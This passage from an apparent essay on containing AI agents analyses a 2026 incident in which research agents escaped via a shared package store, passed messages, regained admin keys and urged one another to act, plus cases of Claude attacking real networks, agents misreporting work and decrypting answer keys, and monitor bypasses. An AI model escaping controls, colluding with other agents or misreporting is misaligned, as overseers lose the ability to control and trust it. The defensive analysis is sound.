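The two failures that a verified kernel addresses mattered less in the attack on Hugging Face than they might seem to. Agents had already reached the internet on July 8, the day before any of them gained root access. When an agent with root access tried to connect directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through the store instead. The July 19 escape came after the attack had ended.

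The store was a confused deputy because it fetched outside material for agents that had no internet access. seL4's integrity theorem would have held throughout. A verified kernel could have helped more if OpenAI had also given each run its own copy of the store, with no shared writable part, because the kernel could then have kept the copies apart. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism recommends this kind of separation. But someone would first have had to recognise that a package store is a link between agents.

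Alhindi's analysis would have shown that link only if the description of the store had included agents' ability to write to it. The kernel enforces the description for seL4's own memory regions. For a large program from another company, the developer has to find out what users can do with it, including uses its makers didn't anticipate.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI first moved all of these research workloads into microVMs, blocked their outgoing traffic and removed the store. In its longer-term plan, technical controls are meant to keep high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached copy of web content for specific jobs. Each workload gets two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and no workload or compromised service should be able to change its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating,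 restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds requirements for monitoring the models' written reasoning. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, using behaviour it had already found, so the monitor would probably do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

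The new rule about stopping may matter more, since alerts reached people in June and early July but didn't end the tests. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the run should have stopped on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

### Delegating part of a task

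Agents also have good reasons to cooperate. For example, the checker might start a helper to investigate a disputed invoice, and the helper might start a translator because the contract is in Finnish. Each new agent needs some authority, and the simplest way to provide it is to hand over the checker's own credential. This seems to be common. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none limits a sub-agent's authority by default. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules are stricter about which server may accept a token, but they don't require an agent to narrow the authority it passes to another.

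DelegateGuard, the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues developed, does require this. A grant names its holder and contains a purpose p, a set of data labels L, a set of operations O, a set of destinations S and a remaining depth d. An agent can create a grant for a sub-agent only if

p′ ⪯ p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d

The primed letters belong to the new grant, and p′ ⪯ p means that the new purpose is the same as the old one or a part of it. For the disputed invoice, the grants might look like this:

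| | Checker | Helper | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | invoices | invoices/dispute | invoices/dispute/translate |
| Data | Orders, contracts | Contracts | Contracts |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | Payer's queue, case file | Case file | Case file |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the helper tried to let the translator write to the payer's queue, the monitor would refuse, because the helper has no such right to give. The translator can't start another agent, since its depth is zero. Unlike the AGENTCAP tokens described earlier, these grants can also narrow which action is allowed and on which resource, though the prototype has no expiry times.

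The purpose is the weakest of these limits because it relies on the agent's own statement, as does the intent in AGENTCAP. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, attackers who manipulated the stated purpose gained nothing, but only because the limits on data and destinations still applied.

A trusted program outside the model derives the first grant from the user's task, and the monitor checks every later action against the grants. In tests with 45 attacked cases, one small open model proposed what the attacker wanted 42 times and another did so 44 times. The monitor blocked all of these proposals.

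In longer runs, where agents exchanged messages and could revise a refused plan, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked cases without the monitor and in nine with it. All nine leaks went through the public code-review comment, as in the tests described earlier. All 45 legitimate runs succeeded. Each check took one or two microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call.

In scripted versions of the same workflows, a plain list of permitted destinations and DelegateGuard both let data out in 20% of attacked cases. The grants made a difference in ten further cases, where DelegateGuard refused actions that the list allowed. In five, a worker tried to act after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues designed these cases to show the difference, so the results don't indicate how often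 it would matter in practice.

Dantuluri and Sundi's own broker also narrows each grant. In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could take all of them if it held the main agent's credential, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed grants. The 1.5 just reflects the size of the tasks in the simulation, and both researchers work for a company that sells such controls. The more useful result is that this number stays the same when the simulated company adds tools, while the number of actions available with the main agent's credential grows.

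### Output that gains trust on the way

Narrow grants limit what a sub-agent can do, but they don't affect how much other agents trust its output. In the runs on seL4, the email agent and the invoice agent passed on a stranger's note, which then reached the coordinator as a message from a fellow agent. Anthropic had warned about this kind of misplaced trust.

Reliably identifying who wrote an entry can make misplaced trust in its content worse. On seL4, the ledger correctly records that the invoice agent wrote a particular entry, because the kernel supplies the writer's identity. But the words may have come from an email, so the approval agent shouldn't treat the writer's identity as a reason to believe them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends keeping two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from.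 The first determines which actions are available to the approval agent. The second determines whether the text that prompted an action should be allowed to prompt it. The invoice agent's note would be legitimate on the first graph, but the second would mark it as untrusted if its text came from an email.

Trust between agents also contributed to the incident at OpenAI. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm there. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation to continue. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's systems, so it could not authorise the first to act on them. Under a scheme like DelegateGuard, an agent can pass on only a grant it already holds, so the message would have changed nothing, provided the monitor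 checked all outgoing traffic.

Other agents read the same board and declined to take part, some on ethical grounds. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That should lead more agents to decline, but with 1,200 agents on the board, an attack needed only some of them to agree.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Agents often queue work, so a sub-agent may start its part after someone has cancelled the whole task. If the accountant withdraws the disputed invoice at noon, the translator might still start work at one o'clock with a valid grant. DelegateGuard allows an action only if its grant and every grant above it in the chain are still active, so cancelling the checker's grant also disables the helper's and the translator's.

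Revocation still blocked 15 of the 45 attacks in the test where the grants carelessly included an extra web address, because those attacks relied on a cancelled grant. However, the translator's program keeps running after revocation and can use processor time unless something like Alhindi's supervisor stops it, and nothing can recall a message it has already sent.

An agent can also leave behind access that other agents later use. On July 13, agents at OpenAI obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials for the package store. On July 19, agents running on a different model found that key in the store and became administrators again. Revoking the first agents' credentials would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could make new ones. OpenAI had to treat everything the agents had touched as suspect, and it began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and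 its storage.

OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board was in use, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent during that training. Wiping the board in July removed the messages but not what the model had learned from working with them, which may help explain why its agents built a new board so quickly. On July 25, OpenAI stopped running and training the model and others derived from it, then moved the affected versions to restricted storage.

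## Harm done through permitted actions

The agents at OpenAI left messages for one another in a package store that they had permission to use. Permitted actions can also cause much more mundane harm. If the invoice company's checker approves a bill for paper that never arrived, and the payer pays it, every component has stayed inside its boundary and every theorem proved about the kernel still holds.

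### The same action in two worlds

A kernel's rules define which component may perform which operation on which object, such as whether the reader may write to the records folder. These rules can be too coarse. CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which web address it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition. This resembles the per-call value checks described earlier.

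Finer rules help, but they have a limit that we can state exactly. Let x be an action and v(x) everything about it that a check can examine. The check's decision is some function g of what it can examine:

permit(x) = g(v(x))

Whether an action does harm depends on the state of the world as well as on the action itself. If a check receives the same input in two states, and the action is harmful in only one, the check must either allow the harm or block the harmless action too. For example, "Approve invoice 4471 for €3,200" is the same call whether or not the goods were delivered. If the company also gives the check access to the delivery record, the result depends on whether that record is true.

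In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found that Claude had attacked real organisations in six of them (Willison, 2026). The prompt had told Claude that everything it could reach was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left internet access available. Claude picked one company because its name matched a fictional one in the exercise. Breaking into the network was Claude's assignment, but it was an intrusion because the network was real. A correctly configured sandbox would have prevented this by blocking internet access, but it isn't enough in the cases below.

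### A false invoice

Suppose a listed supplier bills for 400 boxes of paper but delivers 250. The invoice matches the order and names the right account, so the checker approves it.

Isolation still ensures that the checker can't send the money itself, change the account or alter the bank's records. Limits on values cap the loss:

loss ≤ a × r × t

The most the company could lose is a × r × t, where a is the largest payment allowed, r is the number of payments allowed per day, and t is the number of days before somebody notices. With a ceiling of €5,000, ten payments a day and a review every five working days, it could lose up to €250,000. A daily review would reduce that to €50,000. How often people review the payments therefore matters as much as the ceiling, and a kernel cannot make them do it.

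Preventing the loss requires a second party with different evidence, such as a warehouse worker who counted the boxes. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), if each of two redundant components fails at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two such checks that each miss one false invoice in 50 would together miss one in 2,500. But two copies of one model reading the same record are far from independent and could well miss the same invoices. In Alhindi's prototype, where every payment needs two agents, the second catches the first one's mistakes only if it looks at something the first one didn't.

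### Code that runs somewhere else

Suppose a coding agent working in a microVM without company credentials updates the program that matches invoices with orders. The new code treats a repeated invoice as new if the supplier adds a space to the invoice number. The tests pass, a programmer merges the change, and the company's server runs it that night.

The microVM protected the server while the agent worked. Once the agent's code is merged, it runs with the server's permissions, and the agent's permissions no longer limit it. In *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, Miner (2026) summarises Pillar's findings as an agent writing a file that a trusted program later ran. The developer in that case hadn't meant the file to run with the trusted program's permissions, so the vendor could fix the program. Here, the company wants the merged code to run, so it can't simply forbid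 it from running.

The main check is review by someone who knows what the program is for. AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools* argues that an agent doesn't know the business logic its user wants to preserve, and that users can't put it all in a prompt because they haven't thought through every edge case. A reviewer may not have thought of the extra space either, so the company can also give the matching program its own narrow permissions, run it alongside the old version for a week, and keep the old version ready.

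Going back to the old version stops further double payments but doesn't recover the money already sent. Code that leaves the company is even harder to withdraw. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Scanning led to its removal within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

### A false report

An agent can also do harm solely by misreporting its work. It might say that it checked 312 invoices against their orders when it checked only 296 and guessed the rest.

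Wiblin quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks. He argues that training rewards models for convincing people that a problem is solved, which isn't quite the same as solving it. Anthropic reports that a Claude model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

Isolation helps more here than in the other cases. If a component outside the agent's reach logs every tool call, the agent can't edit the log, and a count of the orders it opened would expose the missing 16. A log can't show whether the agent compared the orders properly, so the company also needs to repeat some of the work. If the agent got a fraction f of a large batch wrong, the chance that a random sample of k invoices includes at least one of them is about

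1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 5% and k = 60, the chance of detection is 95%. If only one of the 312 approvals is false, a sample of 60 has a 19% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore likely to expose an agent that routinely cuts corners, but will probably miss one that lies about a single important invoice. The company must also choose the sample after it receives the report, and whoever repeats the work must start from the original documents.

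### Advice that somebody follows

Suppose an agent can read a company's supplier list but not change it, and its only other permission is to send messages to the company's accountant. It advises her to delete 40 records as duplicates. She deletes them all, including 11 that aren't duplicates.

A participant in carlana's online discussion *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* described an old chat bot built around a language model. The model couldn't choose its server, channels or nickname, and it "never escaped". The accountant's assistant hasn't escaped either. Isolation prevents it from deleting anything, and information-flow control can keep secrets out of its messages, but the accountant has permission to delete records and uses it.

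An employee who acts on an agent's advice is in the position of the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy". She uses her own authority to act on someone else's words, but unlike the compiler, she can ask questions. The useful checks apply to what she does with the advice. For example, the system could keep deleted records for 30 days, or ask a colleague to confirm any deletion of more than ten records. These checks work just as well against bad advice from a consultant. They don't help with advice that takes effect outside the company's systems, such as a recommendation to drop a reliable supplier.

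Reversibility can also help determine which actions people should review. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends explicit authorization for external and destructive actions, and very little friction for routine, reversible ones. Docker sells software for running agents, but the advice follows from approval fatigue, which is well documented. It makes sense to interrupt someone before an agent sends €3,200 or permanently deletes a record, but not before it drafts a reply.

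### Monitors that look for misbehaviour

Whether a monitor can catch harm done through permitted actions depends on what it looks for. *Six results from building agent containment* points out that a list of permitted actions can't also serve as an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm only when an agent departs from the list will miss any harm made up entirely of listed actions, so the company would have to build detection separately.

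Docker suggests looking at sequences and bursts of actions, because thousands of plausible steps can add up to something far from the task. This would catch a component that suddenly made 200 payments, but not one that made a single wrong payment at the usual time.

Another option is to have a model judge whether each action makes sense, as Claude Code's auto mode does. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode in August 2026 that worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something malicious was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Starting or stopping a program can be either harmful or helpful, and the classifier misjudged both. This kind of monitor can consider what an action means, which a kernel can't, but the company then relies on another model's judgement.

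### Does sandboxing suffice for rogue agents?

The incidents of 2026 turned this into a public dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe two camps. AI safety researchers mostly treated the incidents as alignment failures and expect worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners mostly blamed companies that had skipped basic precautions. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, tries to judge other people's arguments on the question.

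Sandboxing can constrain an agent, however capable its model, because the agent still has to open files and network connections, and other software can block it from doing so. In the discussion of agent worms, one participant took this further by describing a model that can output only programs in a capability language, which a computer runs immediately. The model could do "only that which was already tamed and available to do". Another participant, who also advocates capability-based security, replied that such sandboxes were the bare minimum for agents, but wasn't convinced that they solved the problem of misbehaviour.

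An isolated agent can do harm through the messages it is allowed to send to people and other agents. At OpenAI, one agent's messages in a package store could change what another agent did. Green warns that if email or shared documents replaced the store, and independently deployed personal assistants replaced the test agents, the result would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Such a worm could spread even if each assistant ran in a sound sandbox, because the sandbox has to let the assistant carry messages to do its job.

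The case also needs the boundary to withstand attack. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have made the same kind of escape, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. On this view, the escapes are evidence of weak sandboxes more than of capable models. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe agrees that basic practices such as better sandboxing would have stopped the incidents, but limits the claim to today's models, "or maybe three months ago".

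Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model as good at hacking as GPT 5.6-Cyber. Even a harmless feature such as a display gave the model more to attack. This counts against ordinary virtual machines and partly supports using microVMs and verified kernels, which leave out most of those features. However, PwnEscape also worked against Firecracker, one of the most stripped-down products in use. Anthropic says that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down", a problem that fixing bugs doesn't address.

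A sound boundary must also be in the right place, and the record on this is poor. Anthropic's evaluations had internet access by mistake. Green points out that OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package store in July without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. In late September, after announcing stricter controls, OpenAI paused training runs of its newest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through domain name lookups, which had been assumed to carry only names. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, had expected badly configured sandboxes among ordinary users and was surprised to find them at the leading laboratories. An invoice company will probably make such mistakes too.

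The last premise of sandboxing is that whatever the agent may still do is harmless enough. People can learn to avoid the mistakes in using sandboxes described above, but failures of this premise can't be put down to such mistakes, because useful agents need broad permissions. Alhindi notes that agents usually get more access than any one task requires, because nobody knows in advance what the user will ask. He cites an agent whose token covered all of a user's code repositories. It read a stranger's bug report in a public repository and copied private data into public view. AI Village makes a similar point about OpenClaw, a personal agent whose appeal is that it can do almost anything on its owner's computer.

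Anthropic argues for containment, yet it has widened the permissions it gives Claude. In a May 2026 account, it says that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It treats risk as the chance of a failure combined with the damage a failure could do, and says that better training has lowered the chance while the possible damage keeps rising. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly because the possible damage was too great, so a sandbox can limit damage and still allow more than its builders will accept.

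Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the camps. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem and will stay manageable only if companies invest in it. They would put extra money into control before alignment, make companies liable for what their agents do, and set standards for how companies organise this work. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

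Advocates of sandboxing seem to be right about the past incidents, since the agents did most of their damage after reaching networks they should never have reached. Their argument is harder to extend to agents that companies deliberately connect to a bank, a code base or a customer. A misaligned agent that is authorized to make payments can do harm without escaping its sandbox, so the choice of sandbox matters less than who else reviews the payments.

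### Proving that effects are safe

Dalrymple and colleagues propose going further, from proofs about a machine to proofs about what an AI system does in the world. They call the family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

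The evidence can be a proof that covers every input, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing. In the second case, the guarantee for a system A, a world model W and a specification φ has the form

P(A violates φ, according to W) ≤ ε

For the invoice company, φ might be "the company never pays for goods that didn't arrive". Suppose the payer needs a scan from the warehouse before it releases money. If staff in W scan only goods that have arrived, a verifier can prove φ with ε = 0. If W allows a false scan for one order in 1,000, ε becomes 0.001 for each order. If W allows any scan to be false, the verifier can prove nothing useful.

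Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to allow for every relevant effect that might occur, even if it also includes some that couldn't. Logicians call such a model a sound over-approximation. But as the example shows, each extra possibility in W weakens what the verifier can prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for the approach is that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles in a driverless car suggest a low accident rate, but other drivers may behave differently once they are used to such cars. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4%. The comparison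 is encouraging about the value of theory, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for weaknesses that its designers overlooked.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI concede that harm and causation are hard to define in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over specifications. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names two substantial critiques, Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's written piece *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

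A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model of the accountant that allowed any reaction to any message would be sound, but it could not rule out any outcome. A more specific model would exclude some reactions that real people have. The critic adds that if the proposal is only to use such systems where people can verify the answers, its supporters should estimate how much valuable work that covers.

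Another comment in the same discussion calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and argues that a real guarantee would make monitoring a running system pointless. The second point seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only as far as the world resembles W. Somebody has to watch for signs that it doesn't, such as warehouse scans that no longer agree with the stock count.

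Supporters reply that the approach doesn't have to cover everything. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can sometimes define harm for a particular context, and a commenter who accepts most of the criticism still thinks AI could greatly improve software security this way. The cost of proofs fell during 2026, which makes this more plausible, because a program's behaviour is far easier to model than a person's.

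In the invoice company, the matching program is the best candidate for formal proof. If the accounts department defines what counts as a duplicate, a proof could rule out the error with the extra space. Some false reports would also be easier to catch, because an agent that claims to have proved something can submit the proof to a checker. The false invoice is harder to rule out, since any guarantee depends on what happens at the loading dock. For advice, the company could prove that deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days, but it would still have no specification that separates a good recommendation from a persuasive bad one.
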